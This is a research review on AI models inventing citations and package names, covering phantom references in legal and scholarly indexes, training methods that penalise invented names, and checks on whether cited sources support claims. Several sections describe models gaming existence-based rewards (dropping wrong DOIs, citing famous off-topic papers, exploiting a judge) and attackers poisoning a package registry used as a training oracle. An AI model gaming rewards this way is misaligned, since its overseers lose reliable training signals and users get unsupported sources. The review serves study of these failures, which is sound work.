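Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included the fake *Varghese* opinion, though nobody was trying to deceive them. The copy attached to Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* even had a watermark with a warning not to cite it as legal authority. According to UNC Law Library, both databases turned the opinion's citations into links, which led to other fake cases.

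Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text of the opinion with a picture of it, so lawyers could still see what the judge was describing.

The problem recurs because judges often name the invented cases when they discipline the people who cited them. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with a warning about such citations, and Westlaw had 797. Someone who searches for an invented case by name may find it in a genuine court opinion. A person who reads the opinion will learn that the case is fake, but a program that treats any match as confirmation will wrongly mark it as real. This is a particular risk for checkers that search by name when they can't find a case's number.

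Both databases now leave invented citations in the text but try not to link them to anything. They have sometimes mistakenly linked one to a real case at the same volume and page. Lexis is introducing a system to prevent this, which UNC Law Library compares to a quarantine. Lexis also plans to explain what is wrong with each suspect citation, such as an invented case name attached to a real citation number.

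The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. By June 2026, only one other court had cited it, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and warned about hallucinated cases.

### Papers that exist only in other papers' references

Scholarly indexes had this problem long before chatbots. The publisher Elsevier made up a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, tried to find the paper and discovered that neither it nor its journal existed. By then it had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a commercial citation index.

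In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor, recounts that Kroonenberg found many more citing papers in Google Scholar than in Web of Science. The Web of Science citations came from Elsevier journals and conference proceedings, perhaps because some authors had left the example in their reference lists. Two years later, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) put the total at more than 500.

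Google Scholar can give an invented paper its own entry. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them with documents. When it finds no match, it sometimes creates an entry from the reference itself. These entries have the label "[CITATION]" and a citation count, but no abstract. They are useful for works Google Scholar can't read, such as printed books, but they also make an invented paper look like a real one that is hard to find.

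One such paper is "Education Governance and Datafication". Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes finding it cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal Williamson edits. The manuscript credited the paper to Williamson alone. A web search turned up another version, with a coauthor and a different journal and year, but Williamson had written neither. The paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay looked it up. Some of the citing papers were dated before ChatGPT, so the error may have begun with a person, though Tay wasn't sure the dates were right.

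When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognized the fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors. Library software can make the paper look more convincing. Some publishers' sites link each reference to the reader's library, whose software may generate a catalog-style record and offer to order a copy.

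*GhostCite* (2026), a large study of computer science papers, found a similar case in a 2024 security paper that cited a 2018 article about detecting tampered computer chips. Google Scholar had an entry for the article, and the research group behind that paper had cited it repeatedly. But the journal had no such article, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit its records for that year. *GhostCite* suggests that the citation may refer to an internal or restricted document. If so, the article wasn't invented, but it never appeared in the journal named in the reference.

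Cases like this one are a problem for the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which counted some works as real because several papers had cited them. References with only this kind of Google Scholar entry have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections the audit covered.

Researchers' habits make copying likely. In a survey for *GhostCite*, 73 percent of respondents said they mainly get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41 percent said they paste in reference data without checking it. *GhostCite* also traced a wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. The wrong title appeared in 16 of the papers studied and had 220 citations in Google Scholar.

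Zhao and colleagues worry that future models will learn invented references from published papers. Tay doubts that this has much effect, because any one false reference makes up a tiny part of the training data. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but researchers could check whether models reproduce well-known false references unusually often.

People can also manipulate Google Scholar on purpose. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that two researchers in Britain created an academic profile for a cat named Larry as an experiment. His 12 fake papers gained nearly 150 citations within hours. Google Scholar caught the deception after a week, but a less conspicuous fake might have lasted longer.

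OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many citation checkers use, appear safer because they don't create entries for unmatched references. But Tay warns that if their matching is too loose, they could attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

Something like this seems to have happened to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. According to Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognize the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

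In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues distinguish finding a paper in a search from establishing that it is authentic. They examined more than 3,200 papers, mostly about AI in education, and found 69 with at least one reference they couldn't verify. Some untraceable papers appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited them. For a journal article, the journal's own table of contents for the cited volume is a better check, since it doesn't depend on citations.

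## Can models be trained not to name things that do not exist?

Training a language model to give better answers usually requires someone to grade them. But a program can grade thousands of answers without a human judge by looking up the names in a registry, so whether a named thing exists is an attractive training signal.

Ordinary training may even make models more likely to invent things. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent for the final versions.

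Base models rarely cite anything, which explains part of the difference. But among the versions with further training, asking for citations raised the share from 34 to 74 percent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45 percent.

One possible cause is that graders prefer answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi built a scoring program that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they were real. In 86 percent of comparisons, it scored the final version's answer above the base model's, almost entirely because the final version cited more. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favor the models that invent more. It is unknown whether developers' actual rewards have this effect, and Naboulsi notes that the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

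### Adaptive Unlearning

Spracklen and colleagues used PyPI as the grader. They trained two open coding models, versions of DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to stop inventing Python packages. They call their method Adaptive Unlearning. It starts with 20 programming requests that had led the models to name both real and invented packages, and then repeats four steps:

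1. The model writes code for each request and lists the packages the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index and labels it real or invented.
3. The program trains the model on this batch of answers many times before the model writes a new batch.
4. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five batches, the model rewords it without changing the task.

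Training repeatedly on each batch reduced the share of names that were invented from 13.8 percent with one pass to 4.0 percent with 14. Rewording each request up to six times reduced the share from 10.7 to 3.9 percent.

A single answer can contain both real and invented names, so the program gives each token (a word or word fragment) one of three labels, called masks.

| Mask | Tokens | Effect of training |
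|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything except package names | Keeps the model close to its original behavior |
| 1 | Names of real packages | Makes them more likely |
| 2 | Names of invented packages | Makes them less likely |

Training works by reducing a number called the *loss*. For real names, the loss is the standard cross-entropy:

L_CE = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*)

Here *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and the sum covers the tokens with mask 1. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens a higher probability.

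For invented names, the researchers used negative preference optimization (NPO):

L_NPO = −E[log σ(−β log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)))]

In this formula, *y*⁻ is an invented name, π is its probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. E is an average over invented names, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls the strength of the effect. If β is 1 and *r* is π/π₀, the loss for one name is log(1 + *r*). It starts at 0.69, when the probabilities are equal, and falls to about 0.10 once the name is ten times less likely. Making the name even less likely reduces the loss only slightly, so training has a weaker and weaker effect on it. A simpler method, *gradient ascent*, keeps pushing the probability down and can damage the model's other abilities.

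The full loss is the sum of L_CE for real names, 1.25 times L_NPO for invented names, and another cross-entropy term for everything else. An early version without the last term made the models much worse at coding and sometimes caused them to keep writing indefinitely.

| Training | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
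| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Adaptive Unlearning reduced invented names by 88 percent on the smaller model without lowering its coding score, the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks. On the larger model, it reduced them by 78 percent but lowered the score by about four points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invented names and barely lowered its score, so the better method for that model depends on how much coding ability a developer is willing to give up.

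Both parts of the loss mattered on the smaller model, where training with either one alone left about 12 percent of names invented. On the larger model, the part that suppresses invented names accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The test was also fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written its 40 requests by rewording the 20 used in training. The models therefore learned more than the exact wording, but the test doesn't show how they would do on new tasks. Training also affected more than package recommendations. By the researchers' measure, the smaller model's responses to general instructions changed about 70 percent as much as its package recommendations, though its code changed far less.

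Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers could turn the method against its users. If someone has already registered an invented package name, the lookup labels it real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake. The researchers call this *oracle poisoning* and say developers must use a copy of the registry audited for such packages.

Such registrations seem uncommon, since only about 1 percent of the invented names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months. But a model trained on a poisoned list would recommend the attacker's package to all its users. A copy of the index made before the model's release would exclude names that attackers registered after seeing that model invent them, but not names they learned from earlier models.

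Even in the best result, about one name in 39 is invented, so a programmer still needs to check a name before installing the package. Training is most useful when nobody runs that check.

### Rewarding references that exist

In the Stanford project, Goyal used a similar signal to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to cite real papers from memory. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a program looked up their references in Crossref and OpenAlex. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score, or reward, was

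*R* = (*N*_valid − 2*N*_invalid) / *N* − 0.1 *k* / |*S*|

where *N* is the number of references, *N*_valid and *N*_invalid are the numbers that passed and failed the check, and *k* is the number of sentences without a citation, out of |*S*| sentences. An invented reference thus cost twice as much as a real one earned. An answer with no references scored −1, so that the model couldn't avoid penalties by citing nothing.

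After 750 training steps on questions about COVID-19, the share of invented references on 40 other medical questions fell from 85.5 to 76.7 percent. The number of verified references rose from 168 to 287, and 30 of the 40 questions improved. Further training didn't help, and the share had risen to 79.7 percent by the end. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, without this training, did better than any of the trained versions, at 68.5 percent.

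The improvement is statistically clear, but some of it may come from the model leaving out DOIs. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54 to 14 percent. The checker rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, but searched by title if there was no DOI, so leaving out a wrong DOI could turn a failure into a pass. If a little over a fifth of that drop came from leaving wrong DOIs off references to real papers, it would explain the whole improvement. Goyal checked for several ways of gaming the reward, such as repeating the same references, but not for this one. Removing the DOIs from both sets of answers and checking them again would show how much of the improvement remains.

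The penalty for citing nothing was also too small. The untrained model averaged −1.56 and the best trained version −1.31, so both would have scored higher with no references. At least a third of an answer's references have to be real before citing them scores better than citing none. The model never seems to have learned to omit references, and kept citing seven or eight per answer. If it cannot name any relevant papers, though, omitting references may be the most honest response.

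### Real papers on the wrong subject

The reward has a more serious loophole: any real paper earns it. A model could cite the same few famous papers for every medical question and get nearly the full reward.

Goyal found a mild version of this. After training, the model named the *New England Journal of Medicine* 89 times, up from 68. This sometimes helped, since the journal publishes many important studies. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The untrained model had cited a study on the right subject.

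That question also had the largest drop in reward of all 40, so the off-topic papers didn't raise the model's reward there. The example shows the model moving toward famous papers, but not that it had learned to exploit the loophole. Goyal also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with automatic fact-checking scores could score highly with less detailed or less relevant answers.

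Other researchers try to close the loophole by also rewarding the model for citing sources that support its claims. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, bases part of its reward on the share of citations that match a source the system has fetched. The rest of the reward comes from a language model that scores each source 1 if it fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it.

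*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with a weight of 0.6 for support and 0.4 for valid citations. An answer whose citations were all valid but supported nothing would get at most about 0.4 out of 1, which is still more than it would get with invented citations. Training therefore rewards the model for citing real sources even before it learns to choose relevant ones.

A model might also raise its score by citing too much. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, penalizes answers with more than 3.5 citations per source and usually sets a target of two to five different references.

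All this makes the reward harder to exploit, but it again requires a judge, which an existence signal was supposed to make unnecessary. If the judge makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit those instead.

### Can a model recognize its own inventions?

A model might not need a registry if it could tell a remembered reference from an invented one. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this. They asked a model to list computer science titles, then asked it three times, in separate conversations, who had written each one. The model should give the same authors each time if it remembered a real paper, but would probably give different ones if it had made up the title. They also asked it directly whether each paper existed, ten times per title.

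For GPT-4, which invented 47 percent of its titles, the author test had an AUC of 0.878, and the best direct question reached 0.887. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining the methods worked best, but the smaller Llama 2 models did poorly.

The author test fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it named the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper if the model knows its title but not its authors.

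Questioning the model was also more expensive than looking the titles up. Running all the tests on 1,000 GPT-4 titles cost about $74. Searching for the same number on Bing cost $25, and the results agreed with human experts at least 99 percent of the time. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that publication indexes would be more accurate, but they mainly wanted to know whether the models contained enough information to detect their own inventions.

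*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested simpler forms of agreement on 69,557 citations from ten models. About 58 percent of the citations matched a real work, compared with 88.9 percent of those that appeared in at least two of a model's three responses to the same prompt, and 95.6 percent of those that three or more models produced. A classifier that used only the text of a reference had an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on models that weren't in its training data.

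Agreement between models probably works best for well-known papers, since three models are unlikely to all name the same obscure thesis. It can also be wrong, as when all five models in Churilov's package study produced the same 104 nonexistent names. A rule that accepted any name produced by three models would have accepted all 104.

Naboulsi instead used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers as the model processes text. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones was no better than chance at recognizing fabricated citations, with an AUC of 0.434. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from other questions. Existence and truth therefore seem to correspond to different patterns in this model's internal numbers, although the statements and citations also differed in format. Naboulsi probed only one model, with 8 billion parameters,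 and warns that the result doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake.

The citation probe also needs examples that someone has already checked, so a developer would still need a registry to build it. All these methods have an AUC of about 0.88 on their own tests, so they rank about one pair in eight in the wrong order. That may be good enough to choose which references to look up first, but not to replace the lookup.

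### Do models have to invent references?

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a statistical reason why base models invent some kinds of facts. Suppose the training text contains many posts about what people had for lunch. A model that predicts well has to give some probability to posts about lunches that aren't in that text, because people will keep writing them. But the training text doesn't show which of those lunches are real, and nearly all the plausible ones never happened. If the model generates text according to its predictions, it will invent lunches.

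The argument applies to *calibrated* models. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. To estimate how often the next fact will be new, Kalai and Vempala use a method from the 1950s, the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. With at least 99 percent probability,

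hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 *F* / *H* − 7 / √*n*

Here *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once, *C* measures how far the model is from calibration, *F* is the number of true facts, *H* is the number of possible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents. The formula assumes that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *F*/*H* is usually tiny, and with a million documents the last term is 0.7 percentage points. If half the lunches appeared exactly once, a perfectly calibrated model would have to invent nearly half the lunches it described.

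References should be different, because most of them appear more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites may be on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes. *M* is then close to zero, so a model doesn't have to invent references for statistical reasons alone. But the formula gives only a minimum, and a model may invent far more, for example because it doesn't have room to store every title.

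Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, suggests that a model needs to see a paper's details far more than a few times in training to cite it accurately. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, those with more citations in Google Scholar had more accurate references (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale). Accuracy began to improve noticeably at about 90 citations, and references were nearly perfect above about 1,200. The sample is small, and citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training data.

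The theory also allows for training to help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a follow-up by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Further training can make a model avoid errors by making it less calibrated, which increases *C* in the formula. Adaptive Unlearning seems to do this by making plausible but unregistered package names less likely.

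### Citing only what the system has found

Academic search tools avoid most of the problem by searching an index first and then having a language model write an answer from the results, so the model doesn't need to remember references. In one design, described by Tay, the program gives each paper it finds a label, such as R1 or R2, and the model puts these labels in its answer. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a paper from the search and fills in the title, authors and link from the index. If the model uses a label that doesn't exist, the program makes it try again.

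Tay tested 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A citation checker confidently matched 93 of the 100, 14 of them with small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay found they were all real works with faulty records. Some had no DOI, and one was missing the first word of its title, "Cite Unseen". The test was informal, and finding no invented references in 100 is compatible with a true rate of invention of up to about 3 percent. Even so, the result is far better than the 77 percent for Goyal's trained model, although the questions were different.

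The tool can cite only what is in its index, which may include fake papers and leave out real theses. The code that checks the labels is essential, because a model given search results can still add a reference from memory.

Developers can combine retrieval with training. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that belongs with a passage of text. The model can search and read, but its final answer must be a paper it has retrieved from Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent one. It is rewarded only for choosing the paper that the passage originally cited, so it gets nothing for a famous but irrelevant paper, and the reward doesn't require a judge. However, the model also gets no reward for finding a different paper that supports the passage just as well.

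## What can a citation that passes the check still get wrong?

A system that can cite only the papers it has retrieved will rarely invent one, but it can still misreport what a paper contains. People do this too, and court briefs show most of the ways it can happen. Liu and colleagues took some of the examples in the table from real briefs and made the others by altering real briefs.

| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
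|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | "830 F.3d at 511" for a passage on page 514 | A copy with the official page numbers |
| Altered quotation | "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all" | A search of the text |
| Misstated content | Naming the Eighth Amendment as the source of parole officials' powers instead of the D.C. Revitalization Act | Reading the relevant passage |
| Unsupported claim | Citing *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that isn't in the opinion | Reading the whole opinion |
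| Outdated source | Relying on *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a judgment that the court vacated (canceled) on rehearing | The case's later history |

All of these cases exist, so a lookup would find them. Confirming that a claim is unsupported usually takes longer than confirming that it is misstated. A reader can stop at a passage that contradicts the brief, but has to read the whole opinion to show that it contains nothing on a subject.

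The brief that cited *Fletcher* disclosed that the court had vacated the judgment. Without that note, citing *Fletcher* would have been like citing *Baker v. Nelson* as current law.

### One test with five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short passages, to measure how well language models detect these errors. A thousand passages come from the researchers' collection of appeals briefs from before ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are language models' summaries of what a case decided, and 258 of them are wrong. The benchmark groups the first four errors in the table into three types: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, and misstated or unsupported claims.

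The researchers tested models on 390 of the passages. GPT-5 could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, and search and open opinions, using up to 30 steps per passage. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had similar tools. The table shows what share of each kind of error each system caught, including GPT-5's results from an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*.

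| Error | GPT-5, earlier version | GPT-5, revised version | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number from different cases | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misstated or unsupported claim | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Claude Code's percentages are based on the slightly different set of errors in the earlier version, so small differences between the last two columns don't mean much.

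The perfect score for nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks because the researchers, to be sure that these citations were false, used reporters that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A checker can catch these with only a list of real reporters, so they are an easier test than invented citations to real reporters.

Liu and colleagues originally attributed the low score for wrong page numbers to limited access, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers. In one passage, GPT-5 found the *Mohawk* opinion and confirmed two quoted phrases, but the copy it found had no page markers, so it left the page number unresolved.

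The revised results suggest that lack of access only partly explains why the models missed wrong page citations. Only about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers, yet GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pages and Claude Code missed almost all of them. Some of the other copies may have had page numbers from a different reporter than the one cited in the brief, but the models could probably still have caught more of the errors.

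GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. In the revised version, only 40.8 percent of its flags were correct, and it raised about one false flag per passage. Claude Code raised about one false flag for every six passages, and 76.1 percent of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be lower for ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors.

The score for misstated and unsupported claims may overstate performance on real briefs. About six in ten of these errors come from the 300 summaries, and 86 percent of the summaries are wrong. A checker that flagged every summary would therefore do well on that part of the test.

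### Checking a quotation

Finding out whether an opinion contains a particular sentence means checking its content, but it doesn't take any legal judgment. If a search of a complete copy doesn't find the exact words, the opinion doesn't contain them.

The program has to allow for the ways writers mark changes to a quotation. If a brief quotes "[W]here Congress explicitly enumerates certain exceptions", the brackets show that the writer changed the first letter. The program can skip that word and search for the rest. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for the words on each side separately and check that they appear in the right order.

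People miss altered quotations like those in LePhantomCite. In one, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions", which means almost the same thing. An ordinary text search would catch the change immediately. The language models missed some of these errors even though they had search tools, perhaps because they sometimes stopped before checking everything in a passage. A more reliable system would have a fixed program check every quotation and leave the other questions to a model.

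Lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots. One of the old briefs has "avoiding an abrupt change" where the opinion has "an abrupt and unexpected change". The researchers left 22 items in the original briefs as doubtful, 15 of them quotations. Some differences are only stylistic, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking", so someone has to decide which ones count as errors.

An exact quotation can still mislead, like the words in *Obergefell* that only describe the ruling the Court reversed.

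### How often do real sources fail to support the claim?

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a database of legal sources before they answer. Between 17 and 33 percent of their answers contained a hallucination, which the study defined as a false statement of law or a citation that didn't support the claim attached to it. In one example, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court can't excuse a late filing. A check that only confirmed the set of rules exists would have passed this citation, even though the paragraph doesn't exist and a 2004 Supreme Court decision makes the claim unlikely to be true.

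The companies have changed these products since 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Later legal benchmarks have tended to test other abilities, such as finding errors in a brief (LePhantomCite) or comparing a claim with a court decision (*When Citations Mislead?*, 2026). Of the 3,396 claims in *When Citations Mislead?*, a quarter match the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add a plausible detail that isn't in it, such as the trial judge's name or a relevant precedent that the court didn't cite. If the precedent is real, a lookup can't reveal that the court never relied on it.

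#### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, split the answers into statements and compared them with the cited sources, for a total of 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers contained something the sources didn't fully support. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

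If each statement in a five-statement answer had an independent 30 percent chance of being unsupported, the answer would be fully supported only 17 percent of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, so the unsupported statements are probably concentrated in certain answers, though many answers may also have had fewer than five statements.

Web search had already solved most of the existence problem. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, described an earlier round of the same project in which most models gave many invalid web addresses. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem, but up to 30 percent of its statements were still unsupported. The similar percentages in the two rounds show that a model can cite real pages and still have a serious problem with support. They don't prove that nothing improved, because the models and questions changed between rounds.

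Limiting a chatbot to a small set of trusted documents seems to help. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes a chatbot that answers from a fixed collection. Of the 32 answers with a citation, 30 had the information at the cited place, and the other two had it elsewhere in the collection. The test was small, and the chatbot had far fewer sources to confuse than one that searches the whole web.

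#### Research reports

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write a report. A program matched each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts are supported |
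|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six, but fewer than half of its sentences passed the last check. Checking whether a few links worked would give a reader a very misleading impression of the report.

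The support scores may be somewhat too low. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged to only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92 percent of links worked at every setting. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources.

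In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where such errors begin in three open-source research systems, each with several AI agents that pass information to one another. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, extracts from a single web page were wrong 4 percent of the time. When an agent wrote notes combining several sources, 71 percent of the sentences checked had a problem in their content or citations.

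The researchers also measured the share of claims in the final reports that their citations adequately supported. A claim could fail this test because the system had made it up or because the citation was missing or incomplete. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of errors that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of the share of claims that were made up.

| System | Claims with adequate support | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Claims that were made up, roughly |
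|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent looks much worse than AI-Q in the first column but slightly better in the last. Many of MS-Agent's failures were citation problems, such as pointing to its own notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real page that didn't contain it. These results come from only 20 research questions, but they show why a single score for citation support can be hard to interpret.

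### A supported claim can still be false

A support check compares a claim with its source, so it can't detect an error in the source. It can also reject a true claim that has the wrong citation. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from scientific literature, and had the same language model judge whether the cited text supported each answer. Of 41 multiple-choice answers, 25 were supported, and 22 of those were correct. But 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were also correct. Removing every unsupported answer would have reduced the number of correct answers from 37 to 22 and removed only one wrong answer.

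That sample is too small to show that support and truth are unrelated. But a system can give the right answer and cite the wrong page for it, and a reader who wants to verify the answer then needs a better citation.

Journals usually leave a retracted paper online with its DOI, so an ordinary existence check will accept it. A program can easily identify the retraction by searching for the DOI in a list that Crossref distributes from Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers. That search won't find papers that are wrong but haven't been retracted.

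Even a sound source may be the wrong one for the reader. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question from whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A drug trial in healthy young adults may be well designed and accurately described, but an elderly patient may not learn much from it about the drug's side effects. To decide whether a study applies, someone has to consider its design, its participants and when it was done.

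### What each check costs

A lookup needs only the citation, such as "576 U.S. 644", which has twelve characters. A support check needs the text of the source, which may be behind a paywall, and a person or program to read it. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a checker that compares answers with the saved evidence in windows of up to 80,000 characters, or about 20,000 tokens each.

In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 actions to check a legal passage, although the typical passage cited only two cases. It reached the 30-action limit in nearly three out of ten passages.

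*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small models built only to compare a claim with a text can match much larger ones at a fraction of the price. These models still need to be given the right text to compare the claim with.

Human checking is far more expensive. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students $35 an hour to compare sentences with the material an agent had used. Each judgment took about ten minutes, so checking a sentence cost nearly $6, or nearly $12 with two people, plus the pay of a third if they disagreed. By comparison, searching Bing for a title cost two and a half cents in the 2023 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review.

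People don't always reach the same verdict, either. The first two students in the study by Hirsch and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The automated checker matched the final human verdict 76 percent of the time. In medicine, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the SourceCheckup study, found that the program agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88 percent of the time. Two of the legal researchers agreed more often, on 95 percent of a sample of 40 misstated claims, but one of the team's programs had created most of those errors on purpose.

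Much of the difficulty is that a source may support only part of the sentence that cites it. *SurveyGraph* (2026), a paper on a program that writes literature surveys, checked 24 of the program's cited sentences and judged 15 supported, 7 partly supported and 2 unsupported. It reported that 91.7 percent were at least partly supported, but only 62.5 percent were fully supported.

### Is truth always the more expensive question?

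Checking a claim usually takes more work than finding its source, but there are exceptions. Checking a quotation takes one text search once the source is open. An archivist may spend hours looking for a letter that a chatbot invented, while anyone can use an encyclopedia to check the date of the battle it supposedly describes.

Sometimes the easiest way to find a source is to search for the claim attributed to it. In the earlier version of LePhantomCite, GPT-5 was checking a citation to *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise*, a housing case with only a Westlaw number. It looked up the number three times in CourtListener without success. Then it searched the web for the rule the brief attributed to the case and found a government copy of the decision with almost the same sentence. The brief had "requester" where the court had written "developer", and GPT-5 accepted the difference as a paraphrase.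 The search confirmed that the decision existed and supported the claim, but GPT-5 could only infer that the Westlaw number was right.

A number in a scientific paper can match a saved result and still come from the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies papers written by AI research agents, where a checker can compare a reported result with the saved output of the experiment. If the researchers keep good records, comparing the two numbers is easy, but it is harder to find out which of the many saved results a sentence refers to.

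## Do existence checks reduce harm in practice?

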